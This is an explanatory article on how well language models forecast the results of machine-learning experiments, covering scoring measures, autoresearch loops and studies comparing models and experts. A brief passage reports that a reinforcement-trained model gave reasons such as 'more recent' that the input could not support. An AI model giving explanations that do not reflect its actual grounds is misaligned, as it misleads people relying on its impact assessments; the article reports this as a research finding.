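# How accurately language models predict the results of machine-learning experiments and code changes

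## What is being predicted, and how is a prediction scored?

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now carry out machine-learning experiments and also forecast the results before anyone runs them. A researcher may ask a model whether an idea will work, or what score a modified training program will reach. A software developer may ask which tests a code edit will fix and which it will break. A forecast takes seconds or minutes, while the experiment can take far longer and tie up expensive hardware.

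A model can also write an impact assessment, a fuller prediction made before testing of what a change will improve and what it may harm. Developers who trusted these assessments could test fewer changes or adopt some without testing. How far they should trust them has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on how the questions are posed and how the answers are scored.

### One experiment, from baseline to score

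Suppose a program recognises road signs in photographs. Its developers trained it on 40 kinds of sign and tested it on photographs that they had kept out of the training material, where it names the right sign 90.0% of the time. The program together with that score is the baseline. One developer now proposes a change, a word that covers any modification whose effect someone wants to predict: an idea, a setting, a code edit, or an edit to an agent's tools and instructions. Here the change is to add a mirror image of every training photograph, which doubles the training material for free. The developer edits the code, trains the program again from the start and repeats the test. The new score is 88.9%, a fall of 1.1 points. (A mirrored "turn left" sign looks like "turn right" but keeps its old label, so the program has learned something false.)

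*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real experiment. The baseline had a log loss of 0.432, where lower is better. A language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions. After training, the log loss was 0.361.

Two training runs of identical code usually end at different scores if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. If repeated runs of the unchanged road-sign program have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 0.3 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points (0.3 times the square root of 2). A fall of 1.1 points is then larger than chance would usually produce, but a gain of 0.2 is well within the normal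 variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning the unchanged program to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

A change with no effect will appear to help in about half of single comparisons, and no forecaster can predict which ones.

### The autoresearch loop

In an autoresearch loop, an agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) repeatedly proposes a change to machine-learning code, runs the modified code and keeps the change if the score improves. The practice is named after *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which an agent edits a single training file for a small language model. Each run lasts five minutes, so the agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

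*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the loop in which the agent also logs each hypothesis, its result and the reasoning behind it, so that later proposals can draw on the whole history. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a loop that runs in rounds. Several candidates start from the same best model and train in parallel, and that model stays fixed until every trial in the round has finished.

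When scores are noisy, keeping every change that improves the score also keeps some that were only lucky. Two papers use extra runs to guard against this. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts an improvement immediately if it is larger than two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. A smaller improvement needs a second run with a new seed, and both runs must beat the current best. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) doesn't count any improvement until the seed noise has been estimated.

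An agent can propose ten changes in the time it takes to train on one, so someone or something has to choose which to run. In *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026), a language model chooses through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Five proposals make ten pairs, and the model judges each pair in both orders, so it takes 20 short queries to select the one proposal that gets a training run.

That tournament is a selection gate, a rule that uses a prediction to decide which changes to test. An acceptance gate decides which changes to adopt, by measurement or by prediction. A wrong prediction at a selection gate wastes a run or loses a good idea. If an acceptance gate relies on prediction alone, a wrong prediction leaves a harmful change in the program.

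The loops above usually decide whether to accept a change by measuring its results, and the same practice is used in ordinary software. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent edits the source files of a programming tool, and the loop immediately rejects any change that fails the unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). It then tests each remaining change on between 5 and 25 benchmark tasks. If the change causes a regression, meaning that something that worked before now fails, the loop restores the earlier version.

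### Five ways to write one prediction

In the mirror-image example, a model could state its forecast in any of the forms below before anyone has trained on the images. The list treats each of the 40 kinds of sign as one task, which the program passes if it recognises at least nine in ten photographs of that kind.

| Form | What the model would write | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | "Training for twice as long will score higher than adding mirror images." | Run both changes from the same baseline |
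| Up or down | "The score will fall." | Look at the sign of the measured change |
| A number | "The score will be 89.2%." | Take the distance from the measured 88.9%, which is 0.3 points |
| Tasks fixed and broken | "Fixed: 'no entry'. Broken: 'turn left', 'turn right', 'keep right'." | Compare with the tasks whose result changed |
| A probability | "There is an 80% chance that the score will fall." | Compare stated chances with outcomes over many forecasts |

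A numerical prediction of a change's effect also gives the direction of the effect, and numerical predictions for two changes show which one the model expects to do better. But a prediction only of which change is better doesn't show how large the difference is or whether either change beats the baseline.

Studies also differ in how much information they give the model. Bansal and colleagues provide the task description, the complete current code and its score, the proposed change, and the exact lines of code it adds and removes. They then ask the model to predict the new score. Ji and Ding ask which of two proposals is better before either has been written as code. Each proposal comes with a description, an implementation plan and a hypothesis about why it should help.

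### Scoring choices, directions and lists

Pairwise accuracy is how often the predictor picks the better of two options, and random guessing gives 50%. Language models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so Ji and Ding present each pair in both orders. They count a verdict only if the model picks the same option both times, and otherwise treat the result as an abstention.

If a predictor may abstain, two figures are needed to describe its performance. Coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. If it gives verdicts on 80 of 100 pairs and 64 are correct, its coverage and selective accuracy are both 80%. But a loop that has to choose in every case, and tosses a coin for the other 20, will be right only 74% of the time on average. A predictor can also raise its selective accuracy by giving verdicts only on easy pairs,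 which lowers its coverage.

Direction accuracy is how often the predictor is right about whether a change raises or lowers the score. It should be compared with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If 70% of the changes in a collection help, a model that always predicts an improvement is right 70% of the time, so a direction accuracy of 75% is a small achievement. It would be a much larger one in a collection where half the changes help, because the base rate there is 50%.

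Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare, as an 1884 dispute over tornado forecasts showed. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, only 100 of which called for a tornado, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. He claimed an accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate. The exchange is a textbook case in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research centre.

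The base rate of success in a collection of experiments depends partly on the researchers' choices. Ji and Ding count a change as having worked only if it strictly improves the score, so ties, crashes and timeouts all count as failures. In half of their requests, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, so that the collection would include both improvements and declines. Both choices are valid, but direction accuracy on one collection does not carry over to another.

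Finley's problem is severe for lists of broken tasks, because most changes leave most tasks unaffected. Suppose the mirror images in fact broke four of the 40 kinds of sign, including "turn left" and "turn right" but not "keep right". The forecast "nothing will break" would be useless despite being correct for 36 of the 40, or 90%. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of predicted breakages that happened (two of three), and recall is the share of actual breakages that the model predicted (two of four).

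### Scoring numbers

The simplest measure of a numeric forecast is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and measured scores. A forecaster's error should be compared with that of a simple baseline, such as always predicting no change, because a low error can hide a useless forecast. If four changes each move a score by 0.1 points and a fifth moves it by 3.1, predicting "no change" every time gives a mean absolute error of only 0.7 points despite missing the one change that mattered. The size of an error also depends on the score's units, so 0.01 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 but negligible when the score is the error of a taxi-fare estimate in dollars. To combine tasks with different units, Bansal and colleagues divide every predicted and actual change by the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task.

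Another measure, R², is based on a plot with each change's actual effect on the horizontal axis and its predicted effect on the vertical axis. R² is the share of the variation in the predicted effects that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, from 0 to 1. It doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, so R² is 1 even if every prediction is exactly half the true effect. R² is also 1 if every prediction is exactly the opposite of the true effect, so a reader has to check that the line slopes upwards.

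Spearman correlation compares only rankings, ignoring the spacing between points, and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Bansal and colleagues prefer R² because it also accounts for how much better one idea should be than another. They add a rule of thumb for loops with many candidates. If predictions and outcomes follow a simple bell-curve model, the predictor's top-ranked change achieves on average √R² times the best candidate's gain, with both gains measured from the average candidate. An R² of 0.25 would then give half of the best candidate's gain.

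Bansal and colleagues use the slope of the fitted line to measure how well a model predicts the size of effects. A slope of 1 means that predicted effects are as large as actual ones, and a lower slope means that the model underestimates the big changes. However, a low slope does not necessarily mean that the model should predict larger effects. Suppose half of the variation in outcomes comes from things that a careful reader of the code could foresee, and the other half, independently, from things that nobody could. The best forecast would include only the foreseeable half. Its fitted line would have a slope of 0.5 and an R² of 0.5, yet changes predicted to gain 1 point would gain 1 point on average.

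That last property is calibration. Numeric forecasts are calibrated if changes with the same predicted effect have that effect on average. Researchers can test this by grouping changes by predicted effect and comparing each group's average result with the prediction.

### Scoring probabilities

When predictions are probabilities, calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this format and counts refusals as guesses, so that a model cannot improve its score by skipping hard questions. Researchers then sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average is called expected calibration error, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports it among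 other measures.

The Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and gets seven right. The penalty is 0.1², or 0.01, for each correct prediction and 0.9², or 0.81, for each wrong one. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, for an average of 0.25. Saying 50% every time would have given the same average, because the three confident errors cancelled the gains from the seven correct answers. With the same ten answers, the average penalty would have been 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.30 at 100%. When the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule proper if stating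 the true chance always gives the best expected score. Plain accuracy lacks this property because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that always predicting the base rate b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). A model could therefore also score 0.21 on a collection where 70% of changes help by predicting 70% for every change, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between changes. Brier scores are also hard to compare across collections with different base rates. Where only 5% of changes do harm, the same strategy scores 0.0475, which would be a very good score on the first collection.

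Paleka and colleagues illustrate the limits of calibration with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. In this case 20% of the front-runners win, not the stated 10%, so the more useful forecast has the worse calibration.

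The Brier score was developed for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not game, and wrote that anyone who stated only certainties without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". His version ran from 0 to 2 and gave forecasts of yes-or-no events twice the score they get today. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). The ten actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19 (about 0.095), because they gave rain a higher chance on the occasions when it fell.

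## Can a model pick the better of two research ideas or two programs?

Picking the better of two candidates is easier than predicting their scores, and it is enough for a selection gate that has to choose one candidate to run. Researchers have tested language models on pairs of short descriptions of research ideas and on pairs of complete programs.

### Ideas from published papers

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built from AI conference papers. One question describes two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse) and asks which succeeds more often on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score.

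Wen and colleagues used a language model to list the competing methods in each paper's tables of results and summarise each method without mentioning any results. Papers often describe their own method at length and its rivals only briefly, so the summary of a rival came from the paper that had introduced it. The researchers only paired methods from the same paper's tables, because different papers may use different settings, which would make their scores hard to compare. The winner of a pair is the method that does better on more of the benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

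A model that had read the papers could remember the answers. The training text of the study's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ends on 1 June 2024, so every test pair contains at least one idea from after that date. There are 1,585 test pairs, plus 6,000 older pairs for training. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

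The prediction system starts by looking for related work. It writes a search query, retrieves 15 papers from before the cut-off date, summarises each one with the query in mind and throws out the irrelevant ones. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough. Reading whole papers turned out to be important. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without any papers, 38.8% with abstracts only and 53.0% with summaries of the full text. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 then makes the choice. (Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, in this case the 6,000 older pairs and their winners.)

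This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same retrieval, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues concluded that models without fine-tuning do no better than guessing.

That finding is about models from mid-2025, and the scoring made them look less accurate than they were. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, because it would have to guess right twice. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of pairs right in both orders. If it changed its choice on another 20% of pairs (a hypothetical figure), its accuracy with each order scored separately would have been about 62%.

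Training GPT-4.1 only on which option won worked much better than training it to write out its reasoning before choosing. For the reasoning version, the researchers used the model's own earlier reasoning from cases where it had reached the right answer, and accuracy was only 48.0%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. The base model also mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older and weaker, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% when trained on the winners alone.

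A fine-tuned model could score well through a shortcut, such as always preferring the more elaborate idea. To test for this, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose ways the system's favoured ideas might differ from the rest, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% when it favoured the losing one. So the system seems to rely on such shortcuts a little, but it keeps most of its accuracy when they favour the wrong idea. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

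### Experts and unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text) to judge 45 pairs from the test set. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, while the fine-tuned system was right on 29, or 64.4%. Using only the answers of the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the human score to 27 pairs, or 60.0%.

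The experts found the task hard. But the system beat their majority vote by only seven pairs out of 45, and with a sample that small, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 50% to 77%.

The study's best protection against remembered answers was a test on unpublished ideas. An earlier project had collected 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from NLP researchers. Other researchers then spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. It is also well below the 77% the system scored on published ideas, though the unpublished ones were all about prompting and the two sets may differ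 in difficulty.

### Small models trained on leaderboards

A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They collected 11,488 pairs from 724 NLP leaderboards of published results on Papers with Code, a website that has since closed.

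Each of their questions covers one benchmark, so the label doesn't depend on a majority vote across several. They also left out close contests, using only pairs whose scores differ by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. But entries on a leaderboard often come from different papers, so they may also differ in model size or training data. Wen and colleagues had avoided such comparisons for that reason.

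Mule and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong, so random guessing would score 25%. They tested the models on NLP leaderboards, on leaderboards from other fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and on the pairs that Wen and colleagues built.

| Model | NLP leaderboards | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
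| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on winners only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untuned, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

(The untuned small model can score below 25% because it tends to choose by position, and a model that always picked the idea in first place would score zero.)

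The small fine-tuned model beats GPT-5 by 16 points on NLP leaderboards but does no better than GPT-5 in other fields, where its score is 31 points lower. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since the set from other fields includes close contests and GPT-5 also lost 15 points there. The fine-tuned model had apparently also learned a good deal about which kinds of NLP method tend to win, which was of little use for speech or molecules. Dates may have contributed too, because the NLP test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas, while the results from other fields date from 2024 or later.

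The last column is a fairer test of what carries over, because the pairs come from several fields and a different research group. The small model's 67.5% is well above untuned GPT-4.1 and about ten points below the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system. (Mule and colleagues count 1,750 pairs in the set they received, against the published 1,585, so the figures may not cover exactly the same questions.)

The study also shows that the mid-2025 result for untuned models is out of date. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training, compared with 25% for guessing, although its training text may have included many of these results.

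Mule and colleagues trained the model in the third row of the table by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format. Its explanations became shorter during training, and some gave "more recent" as the reason an idea was better, though the descriptions contained no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons and still scored 72.7%, while a third kept its explanations coherent and scored 71.4%. A model can therefore pick the better idea without explaining its choice well, which makes it harder to judge a written impact assessment by the quality of its arguments.

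### Two complete programs

Models have been no more accurate at comparing finished programs than at comparing summaries of ideas, even though a program contains far more detail. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 895 programs that two AI agents had written for 26 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions. Each program is a full solution, from preparing the data to training a model. They paired programs written for the same task and discarded ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438 comparisons.

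Without fine-tuning for the task, DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode picked the program with the better test score 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Always choosing the more complex program gives 50.8%, and guessing gives 50% because the winner comes first in about half of the pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

The model receives the two programs, a description of the task, and a report on the data. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that computes basic statistics, the researchers run it, and a human expert checks that it ran without errors. GPT-5.1 then turns the output into prose. For instance, if 8.5% of the examples are positive and the rest negative, the report states that the data is severely imbalanced and that plain accuracy would be a poor measure of success.

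Zheng and colleagues also measured how much the report helps. With the code and task description alone, accuracy was 56.7%. Adding the bare statistics raised it to 59.0%, and the prose report raised it to 61.3%. Context that did not match the program left it at 56.8%, so the gain comes from facts about the right dataset, not from longer input. The code alone doesn't show whether a program suits its data. Reasoning helped about as much as the report did. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.9% when the model had to answer without reasoning first.

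Model size helped much less. Among five Qwen models, accuracy did not improve noticeably above 30 billion parameters, even in a model with a trillion.

Running two programs does not always show which is better. A developer normally runs a program and scores it on validation data, a part of the available data that the program does not train on. The program with the better validation score had the better final test score in only 72.2% of pairs. The model picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs by reading the code. Its improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was about half the improvement from running both programs, and it took seconds rather than hours.

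Loops usually have more than two candidates. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to rank five programs, its first choice was the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A loop that runs only the model's first choice of five will therefore miss the best candidate about two times in three. The model's skill seems to have stayed constant as the task got harder, since the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about the same for five programs (0.22) as for two (0.24). Zheng and colleagues instead see the 31.1% figure as a failure to scale beyond pairs.

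### Choosing what to run next

Even weak predictions can help an agent choose which programs to run. Zheng and colleagues tried this with ForeAgent, a modified version of AIDE, an agent that searches for better programs by repeatedly writing, running and revising them. At each improvement step, ForeAgent writes ten new versions of the program and compares them in pairs without running any, using only the comparisons for which the model outputs a confidence of at least 0.7. It then runs only the top-ranked version, so each step still ends with a measurement.

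On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, ForeAgent reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the execution time and explored 3.2 times as many solutions as AIDE. The share of human competitors it outperformed rose by a reported 6%. These are averages over only three runs per task, and three of the five tasks were also in the collection of pairs. ForeAgent also made its choices with DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode, which plain AIDE lacked, so some of the gain may come from adding a stronger reasoning model.

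*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial without that difference. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used the open model Qwen3.6-27B both to write the candidate programs and to choose between them. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidates, compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and ran the winner. For each comparison, the model received both plans and both programs, along with earlier programs from the same search and their scores.

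They also tried a version that can run small pilot experiments before it chooses. It might train on part of the data or for fewer passes, within a five-minute limit. This goes beyond prediction, since the model can use the pilot results to choose.

The trial covered 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU per run. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score that any agent has achieved and 1 is the best published result. The agent scored 0.684 when it picked candidates at random, 0.711 with predictions and 0.729 with pilot experiments. It would have scored 0.748 if it had run all 15 candidates every time and kept the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra runs against the time limit. Prediction alone achieved about 40% of the gain over random picking that perfect knowledge of validation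 scores would have given, and pilots achieved about 70%.

With either method, the agent matched the random picker's 24-hour score in about 15 hours, a speed-up of roughly 1.6 times, far less than ForeAgent's sixfold figure. Even with 200 runs for each method, the statistical evidence is fairly thin. On a randomly chosen task, a random run of the predicting agent beats a random run of the random picker 59% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval has a lower limit of 50.7%. For the agent with pilots, the figure is also 59%, with a lower limit of 50.2%.

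Foster and colleagues tested stronger models on 1,000 pairs of programs from past searches on 40 other tasks. Both programs in a pair are revisions of the same earlier program. The models had to pick the one that led to the better final result, counting all later revisions that the search built on it.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.4% |
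| Majority vote of the three models | 68.0% |
| Opus 4.8, after reading all three models' reasoning | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments improved GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, while combining three leading models added only two points to the accuracy of the best one. A team with a little spare computing time would therefore gain much more from short trials than from consulting more models. The trials have to resemble the real run, however. Accuracy was lower when the agent trained on a sample of the data, and it fell sharply when the agent left out the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how fast the model adjusts during training) to simplify the trial.

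The models were also right more often when their reasoning cited measured results from earlier runs in the search (68.3%) than when it didn't (62.4%). When they cited at least five such results, they were right 81.2% of the time. They were right less often when they argued from a program's architecture (64.7%) than when they didn't (67.3%). These are correlations, and pairs with many relevant earlier results may simply be easier to judge.

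Two features of this test probably inflate the models' scores. First, the researchers removed pairs whose final results were nearly equal. On a similar set of 990 pairs that kept the near-ties, GPT-5 scored 59.0%, although its settings may not have been identical. Second, the labels are biased, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. The original searches devoted more effort to programs that scored well early, which gave those programs more chances to lead to a good final result. A model that only recognized which program had the better early score would therefore often be marked correct about the final result.

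### What a choice between two leaves out

Judging an idea takes different knowledge from judging a program. In the mirror-image example, mirroring the training images is a reasonable idea for classifying photographs, and a model that had read a thousand papers might well favour it. But a program that does this to road signs fails, because the mirrored "turn left" signs are mislabelled. Predicting that failure takes knowledge of the dataset, which the data report in Zheng and colleagues' study is meant to supply.

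A good idea can also lose as a program because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. Researchers have already debugged and tuned their implementations by the time they publish results, so comparisons of published ideas mostly exclude such failures. An accuracy of 77% on ideas is therefore weak evidence of how well the same system would do on an agent's first drafts. Foster and colleagues set a task between judging ideas and judging programs as written. They instruct the model to overlook bugs that are easy to fix and choose the program with the better prospects.

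Rejecting an idea saves more than rejecting a program, because it avoids writing the program as well as running it. For the unpublished ideas, writing the program took more than a hundred hours on average.

A tournament among 15 candidates produces a winner even if all 15 would make the program worse. Both search agents check for this by running the winner and measuring its score. Only the test of unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' study consistently compared a new idea with the baseline it was supposed to beat, and that test had just 33 pairs.

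Pairwise accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the two programs are 0.1 points apart or 10. In Mule and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was no more accurate on the easier pairs, where the gap was larger. It was right on 61.9% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 56.0% of those about three apart, though the latter group had only 91 pairs. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 70.9% on the closer pairs to 84.6% on the easier ones. Two predictors with the same overall accuracy could therefore differ widely in how much performance they lose by picking the worse program.

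Finally, a model can correctly pick the better idea without the developer learning that the idea does much worse on one benchmark. Wen and colleagues use a majority rule, so an idea that gains slightly on four benchmarks and drops sharply on the fifth still counts as better.

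## How close do models come to the score an experiment will produce?

A model has to predict a score to show how much a change would improve results, and researchers can then measure how far the prediction was from the actual score.

### Scores from past results and from descriptions

Before language models were good enough to try predicting experiment scores, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, trained a statistical predictor on tables of past results from nine language tasks, including translation and grammatical analysis. It estimated missing entries in the tables from simple facts about each experiment, such as the amount of training data, the overlap between two vocabularies and how closely related two languages are.

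One of the nine tasks was translating TED talks into English from 54 languages. The score was BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one and typically falls between 1 and 40. Ten translation researchers, each with at least three published papers in the field, predicted some of the same scores. The study measured accuracy by root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses than mean absolute error does. Always guessing the average score gave an error of 12.64 points. The experts' error was 9.38 when they saw only the facts about each experiment and 7.29 when they also saw the results for other languages. The statistical predictor's error was 6.04, and only one expert came close.

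The predictor was much less accurate on experiments whose results were unlike past ones. On another translation task, Xia and colleagues varied the amount of training data. The predictor's error was 1.83 points for Turkish to English but 9.97 for Portuguese to English, because very few past experiments had scored as high as the Portuguese ones.

A predictor of this kind needs a table of results from the same task, while a language model can work from a written description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,290 results from 1,519 papers. The goal is to estimate the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, from 0 to 100, given a description of an unnamed benchmark and how researchers ran it.

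GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always predicting the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. This baseline has a slight advantage over GPT-5, because it uses the average of the actual results, which nobody knows in advance. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, had an error of 19.6 in both periods. Seven doctoral students each made 20 predictions, spending two or three minutes on each. Their error was also 19.6, while predicting the average would have given 21.7 on the same cases. GPT-5 did better than the students on those cases, but the trial was small.

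Remembered results do not seem to explain much of this. GPT-5's error was almost the same on the 2025 papers, which came out after its training data ended. Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average.

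The descriptions may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. A language model wrote them from the finished papers, and the researchers gave it the score so that it could find the right table entry. A check of 60 descriptions found no leaked scores, but a model given a low score may still have emphasised the benchmark's difficulty. Some descriptions also contain strong hints. One covers radio puzzles that callers solve within seconds, and another covers puzzles from the same programme that listeners may think about for days. GPT-4o scored about 65% on the first set, against a forecast of 68%, and 6% on the second, against a forecast of 14%.

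Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy scores. They found that about a third came from predictions that stayed too close to the score of random guessing, and another third from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning.

Predictions that are off by 15 points can still distinguish an easy benchmark from a hard one. But many changes to a program move its score by only a point or two. A developer considering a change already knows the baseline score and needs a prediction of the difference the change will make.

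### Predicting the effect of a change

Bansal and colleagues tested this on eight past competitions from MLE-bench, whose tasks include identifying dog breeds, estimating taxi fares and cleaning up scans of stained documents. They started each task with a program that would have placed near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. A language model proposed and implemented four changes to it, then proposed two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, making 12 ideas per task. Three models did this on all eight tasks, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 remained after the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions.

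Half of the ideas were meant to worsen the score. These had to be changes a competent researcher might propose in good faith, with no deliberate bugs, and the text could not hint at the expected result.

Five models then predicted the score after each change, using their highest reasoning setting. Three were leading commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last column of the table comes from the √R² rule.

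| Predictor | R² | Direction accuracy | Top-ranked idea's expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

About 43% of all the ideas improved the score, based on an average of the published success rates for each group of ideas. Always predicting that a change won't help would therefore get the direction right at most 57% of the time. Opus 5.5 beats that by 25 percentage points, and Kimi K3 beats it by 12. Every model predicts the direction better when the smallest changes are left out, because their direction may depend on chance.

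The gap between the best and worst models is much wider on R² than on direction. Kimi K3 correctly predicts whether a change will help in more than two-thirds of cases, but it is poor at predicting which changes matter most, and its R² is about a quarter of Opus 5.5's.

When the models tried to improve the score themselves, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. An autoresearch loop that uses Kimi K3 to propose changes therefore has more bad ideas to filter out, and Kimi K3 is also the least able to filter them.

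### Two ideas, and the differences between tasks

In one competition, programs predict whether people who asked for a free pizza on Reddit received one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. A request with a known giver has presumably succeeded, so the column nearly reveals the answer. The score improved by 2.75σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. Given the same proposal and code, Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54σ.

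Opus 5.5, the best predictor, was badly wrong about one change to the dog-breed program. The program first fits a simple classifier to 2,048 features of each photograph, then uses the result as the starting point for further training. GPT-6 Astra, which had been told to worsen the score, proposed making the classifier's penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Only to make the change look reasonable, it wrote that smaller weights would suit a task with many overlapping features and few photographs of each breed. Both models expected the change to do harm, and Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ. The score instead improved by 1.00σ, which is consistent with the reason GPT-6 Astra gave.

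Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds and 0.43 for cleaning up scans, the two image tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 for a tabular-data task to 0.02 for identifying leaves.

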